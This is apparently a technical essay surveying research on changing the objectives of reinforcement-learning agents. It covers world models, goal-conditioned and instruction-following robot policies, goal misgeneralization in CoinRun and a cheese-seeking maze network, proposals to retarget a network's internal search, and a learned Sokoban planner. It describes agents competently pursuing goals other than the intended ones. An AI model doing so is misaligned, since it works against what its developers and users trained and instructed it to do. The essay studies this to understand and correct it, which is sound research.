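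*Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) includes changes of reward in its experiments. The method freezes a world model and uses a second network to generate small adjustments to it from a few seconds of new experience. This worked better than further training by gradient descent. But both networks had trained on a family of related environments, so adapting to this kind of change was part of their training.

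### If the agent receives the new reward

All the agents in the LoCA experiments had to discover the change in reward themselves. Wan and colleagues contrast this with transfer learning, where the agent knows which task it has to solve. In a true swap, the user supplies the new reward function, so an agent's failure to notice that T1 has lost value is not evidence that the objective and the skill are inseparable. This objection applies to only some of the four causes of failure.

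| Cause of failure | With the new reward function supplied |
|---|---|
| Values change only where the agent is | Remains |
| The model depends on the old policy | Remains |
| Old rewards in the replay buffer | Goes away, because the agent can relabel them |
| Forgetting after the buffer is cleared | Goes away, because there is no need to clear it |

The results for PlaNet and DreamerV2 are therefore weak evidence against swapping objectives. Once local forgetting had corrected their reward predictors, both agents adapted with their usual planning or training methods, so supplying a reward function would probably have been enough for them to adapt. That function would have to apply to every stored state, because if the user provides only a few labelled examples near T1, the old labels elsewhere may again be wrong.

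The objection does not apply to the planner that updates only its current state, because its reward table was already essentially correct by the end of the second phase. It had visited the only place where the reward had changed, but it failed because its values elsewhere were out of date. MuZero would probably have similar trouble. Relabelling its stored rewards would not change its stored value estimates, so it would have to search again from old states to replace them, with a policy prior that still favours T1.

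An agent may lose skill at an earlier task even if its world model and reward predictor remain accurate. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all of the agent's experience. The reward predictor still identified success on the second task as well as ever, but the actor had lost much of its skill at that task. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had proposed that keeping the world model accurate would help preserve performance on earlier tasks.

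Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained the actor on imagined experience of the second task. DreamerV3's usual training failed in all three runs. In one, the score rose to 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, and in another it dropped to zero. Training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined attempts succeeded in all three, with scores of at least 0.85. The model therefore contained the information needed for the task, but the usual training could not reliably turn it into behaviour. The experiment used a small agent and restored an old skill instead of introducing a new objective. The result may still help explain why DreamerV3 failed to adapt when Tamassia and colleagues kept its dynamics fixed.

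In another respect, LoCA is easier than many real swaps. T2 gave a reward from the start, so the agent had a reason to represent it and learn how to get there. LoCA therefore does not test cases where the new objective depends on something that never affected the old reward, such as the position of the box that a value-equivalent model may ignore.

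## Goal inputs in larger networks and broader training

Most of the agents in the LoCA experiments were small, and each had trained in one environment with one or two rewards. Larger systems train on hundreds of tasks, so a new objective is more likely to resemble one they have already trained on. Scaling up may make the objective easier to swap, depending on whether it increases the size of the network, the amount of data, or the range of goals in that data.

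### Goal-reaching networks with up to 1,024 layers

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper networks with the contrastive method, in which an agent learns to tell its real future states from random ones. The agents had no demonstrations and explored simulated environments on their own. They were scored on how many of 1,000 steps they spent near the goal given as input.

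Increasing network depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 raised scores two- to fivefold on robot-arm tasks, more than twentyfold in long mazes and more than fiftyfold with a humanoid body. The improvement often came in jumps. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the goal, and with 16 it walked there upright. With 256, it learned to vault over a wall. In the maze with that wall, scores kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Depth mattered more than the number of parameters. Eight layers of 256 units beat four layers of 2,048 units in all three environments where they were compared, although the wider network had about 35 million parameters and even a 32-layer network of 256 units per layer has only about 2 million.

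The deeper networks seem to have learned more about their surroundings. In one maze, a four-legged robot had to start by walking away from its goal. The 4-layer network's values mostly followed straight-line distance to the goal, so they were high on the wrong side of a wall, while the 64-layer network's values followed the corridors.

To test generalization, Wang and colleagues trained agents only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested them on longer journeys through the same maze. The 4-layer agent solved only the easiest, which were 4 units long. The 16-layer agent did moderately well, and the 64-layer agent sometimes reached the most distant goal. Depth therefore helps with stitching, which means combining parts of short journeys into longer ones. But the agents had trained throughout this maze, and the experiment tested only objectives that were places to reach.

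Another experiment separated the effect of the network's capacity from the effect of its data. One agent, the "collector", explored while a deep and a shallow network both learned from its experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, so extra layers could not make up for gaps in the data's coverage.

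The benefit of depth also depends on the algorithm. Methods that learn values from their own later estimates gained nothing from more than 4 layers, even with hindsight relabelling. In preliminary tests on OGBench, where agents learn from fixed recordings, depth hardly helped the contrastive method either. This is a little surprising, because the deep learner in the collector experiment benefited from depth without controlling its data, although those data kept changing as the collector improved.

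### One agent for 80 tasks, then 200

TD-MPC2, the agent that learned nothing useful in the *DINO-WM* comparison when it had no reward, can also train on many tasks at once. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, give each task an *embedding* $e$, a list of numbers that the agent learns along with everything else. The agent has five parts:

$$z = h(s,e), \quad z' = d(z,a,e), \quad \hat r = R(z,a,e), \quad \hat q = Q(z,a,e), \quad \hat a = p(z,e)$$

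The agent has an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy that supplies candidate actions to the planner. The planner scores each plan by adding its predicted rewards to the estimated value at its end.

Changing $e$ changes the objective, but $e$ is an input to all five parts, including the dynamics. This is useful because the tasks involve different bodies, and a robot dog moves differently from a robot arm. Tasks that share a body or objects also have more similar learned embeddings than tasks that share an objective such as walking or running. The embedding therefore combines what the agent should do with what it is controlling, and the model could predict different motion for "walk" and "run" even when the legs are the same. Dreamer 4 prevents this by not giving the task to the part that predicts the future.

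Hansen and colleagues trained five sizes of this agent on the same 545 million recorded steps from 80 tasks. The maximum score is 100.

| Parameters (millions) | 1 | 5 | 19 | 48 | 317 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16.0 | 49.5 | 57.1 | 68.0 | 70.6 |

Because the data stayed the same, the improvement comes from size, but it is an improvement on the training tasks, and the last sixfold increase in parameters added only 2.6 points. A new task has no embedding, so the researchers had to fine-tune the agent to test it on one. They trained a 19-million-parameter version on 70 tasks, then fine-tuned the whole network on each of ten others. After 20,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as an agent that started from scratch. This transfer is useful, but it isn't a swap of objectives, because fine-tuning could change every part of the agent.

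Newt, the successor to TD-MPC2, replaces the learned task embedding with a written instruction that describes the agent's body and the task. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) used a frozen language encoder to turn each instruction into a vector, so the encoder can also produce one for a new task. As in TD-MPC2, the dynamics model, value function and policy all take this vector as input. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Newt trains all three jointly.

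With 20 million parameters and 200 training tasks, Newt averaged a score of 0.438 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version without instructions averaged 0.371, or 85% of that score. For many tasks, the agent could apparently tell what to do from its observations alone. Instructions helped most in groups of tasks such as RoboDesk, where the scene looks the same whichever object the robot is supposed to move.

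Hansen and colleagues also tested Newt on 20 tasks outside its training set, some with unfamiliar bodies. Given only the new instruction, it scored 0.192, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task, it scored 0.868, while an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps scored 0.480. Newt had clearly learned skills that it could adapt quickly, but it could apply few of them from the instruction alone.

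Some of the new tasks involved pushing an object whose name Newt had never encountered in training. Replacing that name with "cube", which was wrong but familiar, raised success from 0.3% to 21.0%. The robot and the object were the same, so Newt already had some ability to push the object, but the correct instruction failed to trigger it. Familiar words did not always help, since the same replacement lowered success on pick-and-place tasks from 10.5% to zero. Hansen and colleagues regard language understanding as a bottleneck. Newt trained on one fixed instruction per task, so it had only 200 examples of how instructions relate to behaviour.

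### Robots that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text. It takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Researchers hope the network's general knowledge of language will let the policy follow instructions that never appeared in the robot data.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, compared such models with DreamZero, which starts from a video-generation model instead. DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and predicts future video and the robot's movements together. Ye and colleagues write its prediction as a product:

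$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}, c, q) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}, c, q)\; p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video}, q)$$

Here $c$ is the instruction and $q$ describes the robot's joints. The second factor does not include the instruction. The instruction determines what should happen in the video, and the robot needs only the movements that would make it happen. In practice one network learns both factors, so the separation is not strict.

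DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot and was then tested on ten tasks that were not in that data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. Each task had eight trials with unfamiliar places and objects. DreamZero averaged 39.5% task progress, which gives credit for partial completion. The pretrained vision-language-action models reached 16.3%, although they had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data before training on the same 500 hours. On a second robot, DreamZero made 49% progress, compared with 31% and 33% for two such models, but it fully completed only 22.5% of its attempts.

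Ye and colleagues noticed that the pretrained baselines often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction. Reaching and grasping are part of many tasks, so this habit earned partial credit. DreamZero failed mostly because its predicted video was wrong; it usually carried out the movements the video showed. The researchers then added 20 minutes of video of another robot doing nine of the tasks, with no record of its actions. Progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. The tasks were no longer new to the model, but it had learned more about what to do without further examples of how to move its own arms.

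### Changing the instruction and keeping the scene

A test that changes only the instruction gives stronger evidence than an observation that robots grasp regardless of the instruction. Several groups have run such tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket received a string of random letters in place of its instruction and made nearly the same movements as before. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle used to be.

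In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that never received instructions. They compared it with an ordinary version on four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Group of tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three groups, each scene belongs to a single task, so a policy can succeed by recognising the scene. In the Goal group, several tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The group has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a robot would score by picking a task at random. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, the policy without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the ordinary policy. High scores on many robot benchmarks are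 therefore poor evidence that a policy uses its instructions.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested six vision-language-action models, recording where the gripper first closed, and found two ways in which the policies fail. One test kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it. Three of the models still went to where the scene's original task would have sent them. Competently pursuing an unintended goal in a new situation is called *goal misgeneralization*. The other three, all from the π family, responded to the new instruction, but they had learned to associate an object's name with a location and usually went to where the requested object had been during training.

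In a second test, the researchers moved the requested object and left the instruction unchanged. Five of the six models almost always sent the arm to the object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Its attention weights linked the object's name to the new position in the image, so it had located the object even in many attempts where the arm went elsewhere.

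Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect π0.5's movements, one through the network's representation of the image and the other directly to the part that produces actions. By a stricter count, the intact model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. It never did so with the image route blocked, but succeeded 64 times with the direct route blocked. In the original scenes, where objects were in their usual places, the two routes did not conflict, and the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked.

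This led to a fix that needs no training. It measures how much each route changes the predicted movement, then strengthens the effect of the image route and subtracts the effect of the direct one. On a larger test with moved objects, the fix raised the rate at which π0.5 reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the rate at which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Part of the model's apparent lack of skill was therefore a problem with how the objective reached the arm.

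### When the scene gives the task away

Gradient descent changes a network's weights only in ways that reduce its training error. If the scene always reveals the task, a network that uses only the scene can predict the right actions as well as one that also uses the instruction.

Suppose that in training, the walls of the five-cell corridor are red whenever the goal is cell 5 and blue whenever it is cell 1. A policy that goes right when it sees red and left when it sees blue makes no errors, so training does not push it further to use the goal input. If someone then sets the goal to cell 1 in a red corridor, the policy still goes to cell 5.

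Lian and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action once the scene is known. $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. It is zero if each scene has only one instruction, so the instruction adds no information. If a scene appears with ten equally common instructions, the uncertainty is about 3.3 bits, and a policy without the instruction has to guess.

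The bound describes the data and doesn't determine which of two equally good cues a network will use. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. The small model SmolVLA never followed the camera angle instead of the instruction, but larger models did. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language network with PaliGemma, which π0 uses, made it highly prone to this error. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL, the network with the best general benchmark scores, also made the error often. All the models learned from the same data, and neither size nor general ability predicted which would use the instruction.

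### Network size and variety of data

DreamZero is a rare study that changes size and variety separately. Ye and colleagues did smaller training runs of each model and tested the resulting models on easy pick-and-place tasks. The "repetitive" data had as many hours as the "varied" data but covered only 70 tasks, with many similar demonstrations of each.

| Model | Parameters | Data | Task progress |
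|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Repetitive | 33% |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | Varied | 50% |
| DreamZero | 5 billion | Varied | 21% |
| Vision-language-action model | 5 billion | Varied | 0% |
| Vision-language-action model | 14 billion | Varied | 0% |

A larger model and more varied training both helped DreamZero, but increasing size did not help the other model, which often hovered near objects without touching them. The tests used familiar kinds of task in unfamiliar places, so the scores mostly measure skill and do not show whether a larger model is more likely to follow a new instruction.

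The LIBERO results address that question more directly. Lian and colleagues trained one policy on all four groups of tasks, so its size was the same throughout. The instruction was nearly irrelevant in the three groups where each scene had only one task, but essential in the fourth, where a scene had several. They mainly recommend collecting more data that pairs the same scene with different goals. More data of the usual kind would leave the shortcut intact, because each new scene would still have only one task.

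A different training objective can also improve results without new data. LangForce, by Lian and colleagues, rewards a policy for actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it would be from the scene alone. It raised average success on simulated tasks with an unfamiliar appearance from 55.2% to 66.5%. Gerigk and colleagues instead train the visual part of the network so that a classifier has trouble identifying the task from its output, which makes the instruction the more reliable cue. In their tests, this often eliminated the shortcut.

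Pairing each scene with several goals would probably not be enough for the π models, which already respond to the instruction. If the butter is always in the same place during training, a policy can predict where the arm should go from the word "butter" alone, even if other instructions ask for other objects. The data would also have to pair the same instruction with different arrangements of objects, so that the policy needs both inputs to choose the right movement.

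Agents that learn to reach goal states get much of this variety automatically, because using later states as goals pairs each starting state with many goals and each goal with many starting states. This may be why the deep networks of Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues learned to use their goal input, while much larger robot policies learned to ignore theirs.

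## Goals that form inside the network

Unlike the robot policies that ignored their instructions, most reinforcement learning agents have no input for the objective. An engineer trains them on one reward function, which the finished agent does not use when it chooses actions. If such an agent pursues a goal, the goal must be somewhere in its weights, in a location that no one chose.

### A coin at the end of every level

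*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. They call the reward used in training the agent's *intended objective*, and the reward it appears to maximise in a new environment its *behavioural objective*.

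Their best-known example is CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

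During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behaviour, so the reward could not favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training environment, but in some other environment every policy optimal for the second does very badly on the first. Then some capable agent fits the first objective perfectly in training but pursues the second in the new environment. The proof does not show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

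Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made misgeneralization much rarer, because it broke the link between the coin and the end of the level. The levels already varied a lot in layout, but that variation had not helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins wherever they were placed.

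The original agent's exact goal is harder to identify. In training, moving right also meant going to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish the two goals. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that its goal was to move right. However, its critic gave the highest values to states just before the wall, and adding a coin did not significantly change those values. The actor and critic ended up with different objectives, even though the actor had learned from the critic and the critic from the reward.

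An agent with a goal input can have a similar fault. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that heads for the nearest region that resembles its goal in its learned representation, even when a shorter path leads to the goal itself.

To make the distinction between the two kinds of failure precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent takes:

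$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over the possible reward functions. The second is its probability if the agent is running some fixed policy $d$, averaged over policies. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or policy was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization means that the first probability is higher even though the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point changed had a 7% probability. The calculation is intractable in large environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agent's behavior.

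The CoinRun experiment shows that competence can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not. The agent's behavioural objective was probably the same before and after the coin moved, and only the test exposed it. The experiment doesn't show that the goal is a separate part of the network, or that anyone could change the goal or the competence without affecting the other. In training, getting through a level always meant getting to the right, so the skill and the tendency to go right may be the same set of habits.

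### Goals that survive retraining

If the reward doesn't determine an agent's goal, something else must. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) did this on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes, such as a red cross or a black diamond. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

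The agents' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in 89.7% of unseen pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, the reverse of the earlier result, so the feature an agent picks up seems to depend on details of the setup.

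The agents trained in two stages are more relevant to swapping objectives. An agent that had first learned to pursue one object still valued that object's features after three million steps of training on another, even if the second object shared none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's other features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what the agent ended up preferring. An engineer who retrains an agent on a new reward may add a goal without removing the old one, and tests on the new task alone would not show that the old goal remains.

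Brown and Young could also predict these preferences from the training history, using a model with only a few variables. But the variables summarise behaviour, and finding something in the network that corresponds to them is a separate problem.

### Retargeting the search

Finding the goal is the central step of a proposal by Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It rests on two assumptions. One is that a capable AI has an internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". The other is that it develops a general-purpose search, a process that takes a target and looks for ways to reach it. Given good enough tools for reading networks, the method has three steps:

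1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to the desired target.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

If this worked, it would not matter which goal the network had learned in training. People would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

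Commenters on Wentworth's post mainly attacked the second assumption. Exhaustive search is far too slow for hard problems, so an efficient system relies on shortcuts, and many shortcuts work for only one goal. One commenter gave the example of asking the chess program Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has during a game. Its rules of thumb for judging whether a move helps to win would be useless, as would its table of solved endgames. Another noted that A\*, a standard search algorithm, needs both a goal and an estimate of the remaining distance to it, so retargeting A\* means changing both.

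Wentworth replied that a system can generate such estimates for whatever goal it has. For example, the straight-line distance through a maze, ignoring the walls, is a usable estimate for any destination. He also argued that a good search has to accept new targets, because it solves a hard problem by calling itself on smaller ones. Retargeting would change only the outermost call. The commenter who had raised A\* accepted that a learned system could work like this, but still expected real systems to rely more on habits tuned to their training.

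MuZero supports the commenters' view. Its designers know exactly where its search is, so the hardest step is already done, but its policy prior and learned values would still steer that search towards the old reward. However, MuZero trains on one objective at a time, so it gains little from a search that accepts others. The argument therefore depends on how varied a system's training has to be before general shortcuts become more efficient than specialised ones.

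### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese that always lay near the top-right corner of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find and edit the goals of one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters.

When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the point where the routes split, predicted which way it went with 82% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length, so nearby cheese seems to attract the network even if the path to it is long.

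The researchers found 128 grids of activations about halfway through the network, each laid out like a map of the maze. They inspected the grids and saw that 11 of them followed the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the activations in those 11 grids with ones from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

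They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured success as the average probability of each move along the direct route to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 with one grid edited and 0.695 with all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the old goal still affected how well the network could pursue a new one.

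Mini and colleagues also recorded how the activations changed when cheese was present, and when the top-right corner was higher up. They then added or subtracted these differences.

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Subtract the "cheese" difference | Much less likely to go to the cheese |
| Add the "cheese" difference | No change |
| Add the "corner" difference | More likely to go to the corner |
| Subtract the "corner" difference | No less likely to go to the corner |

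Subtracting the difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it had no effect, though it should have if the difference controlled how strongly the network pursued cheese. Most of these edits therefore seem to change the network's information about where the cheese is, not its tendency to approach cheese. Giving a goal-conditioned policy new coordinates works in a similar way. The cheese is visible in the image, so in effect this network already had a goal input. The edits can supply a new location, but nobody has used them to make the network avoid cheese or visit two places in order.

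*ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot model's internal representation of the future with one that predicted a different target object. This changed the robot's commanded movements but didn't redirect them towards the new target. On balance, they shifted by about 4 mm in favour of the original one. The test was exploratory, with only two comparisons from the same starting position, so it doesn't rule out that such representations carry the goal.

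### Transplanted weights in Craftax

In the maze, the goal was a visible object. An experiment with Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, was designed to find goals that the agent would have to keep track of on its own. Craftax rewards a long series of achievements, so a player has to gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer with about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps without a world model.

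The researcher first used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. The probes accurately predicted the agent's likely goals and subgoals, but so did probes that received only the raw observation. In Craftax, the surroundings and inventory often make a player's next step obvious, so the probes could be accurate even if the activations contained no separate record of the goal. Adding the directions found by the probes to the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

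Editing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and then moved some of the changed weights into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned copy on the new reward.

At least 99% of the network therefore stayed the same while its objective changed, which is good evidence that most of its competence could serve several objectives. The researcher more cautiously interprets the transplanted weights as strengthening reflexes tied to particular goals. For example, the agent already had habits that led it to gather coal, and the new weights may make it act on those habits more often. There was no sign of a common set of goal weights that someone could set to any goal, or of long-term reasoning that such weights could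 direct.

This interpretation is plausible but not certain. A linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and a probe on the observation may succeed for reasons unrelated to how the agent works. The test was also easy, because nearly all the rewards were for things the agent had already learned to do in ordinary play. Each transplant required first fine-tuning a copy of the agent on the new objective, so the method shows where a change of objective can be stored but does not provide a way to write a new one.

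### Planners that nobody built

Wentworth's proposal requires an agent with an internal search, and the best-studied candidate is a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network has 1.29 million parameters and runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move. It has no explicit world model, and its training algorithm is model-free.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) showed that such a network plans anyway. A probe could use the activations for each square of the board to predict whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed connected routes. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and improved when the network had extra time before moving.

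The researchers then built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the agent's plans by changing the activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along the longer route in 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

These edits change the route but not the goal, since success meant solving the level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that once they stopped forcing a similar network to keep a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. They could read box movements from the network up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing the values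 of complete plans.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained more of the mechanism. Certain grids of activations each represent a direction of movement, and a high value on a square means a box there will move that way. The weights between these grids extend a path by one square at a time, so they contain part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

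This let the researchers change the network's competence directly without changing its goal. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it could keep longer paths stable and solved a 40 by 40 level.

Changing the goal would be harder, because its parts are in different places. The training reward gives points for boxes on targets and subtracts 0.1 for every step. The network's paths start from the targets in the image, so the observation supplies that part of the goal. The step penalty does not appear in the values along a path. The network favors short routes because a short path connects a box to its target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. To remove this bias toward short routes, an engineer would therefore have to alter the planning mechanism.

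Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues consider this network the first agent known to be a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the strengths of competing paths amount to a value function, and the researchers say these strengths differ from an ordinary value function in several ways. Even so, the network has a plan that people can read and change, which none of the earlier agents without a world model clearly had.

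Sokoban is a poor test of whether such a planner can take a new objective. Every level has the same objective, and the game marks the targets on the board. Writing a false target into the activations would be much like writing false cheese into the maze network. A stronger test would ask for something the game never rewards, such as lining the boxes up along a wall. But a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable, and the network has learned to avoid such pushes. If it failed to line up the boxes, it would be hard to tell whether its search had failed to use the new objective or habits learned for the old one had interfered.

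## What skill at many goals implies about a world model

Researchers studied the Sokoban network's activations to discover that it plans. Richens and colleagues instead considered only an agent's abilities, and proved that an agent with enough skill at long tasks must have learned a model of how its environment works. Anyone who observes how the agent responds to different goals can work out the transition probabilities of its environment, so its policy must contain that information. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, by contrast, had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it perceives.

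### Sequential goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem is about policies that take a goal as an input. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, either now, on the next step or at any later time. A *sequential goal* is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* $n$ is the length of the list. Goals can also offer alternatives: a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

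The *failure rate* $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\text{success} \mid \pi)$$

If the best policy achieves a goal 40% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 has to achieve it at least 20% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that its policy involves no randomness. The policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

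$$|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

The first bound is useless, since no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by more than 0.5. The last row shows that longer goals can compensate for a high failure rate. Even an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as it could must have learned an accurate model if it does so on goals with 10,001 steps.

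Rare events are an exception. At depth 101 with no failures, the error bound for a transition with a probability of 0.01 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might act as if that transition never happened.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose cell 3 of the five-cell corridor is icy. A step right from there reaches cell 4 with a probability of 70%, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure can find it by offering the agent, which starts in cell 1, a choice between two goals:

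- Step left first, then try to step right from cell 3 ten times, with at most $k$ successes.
- Step right first, then make the same ten attempts, with more than $k$ successes.

The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its first move amounts to a bet on the number. It should bet on "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switch to "at most $k$" as $k$ grows. With ten attempts and a 70% success rate, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an optimal agent switches at $k = 7$. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives 0.7, which matches the success rate. If the success rate were 50%, the agent would switch at $k = 5$.

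An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may sometimes make the worse bet, so it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. More attempts give a finer estimate but require deeper goals. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for stepping right from cell 3 and one for the result, so ten attempts plus the opening move give a goal of depth 21.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of cell, action and next cell recovers the whole transition table. The agent only has to be good at these bets, not at every goal of the same depth. In principle, then, skill at a fairly small set of simple tasks can imply enough knowledge to plan for any other objective. MuZero's success does not conflict with this, because the theorem requires skill at many objectives and MuZero is skilled at one.

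### Short-sighted agents and a small experiment

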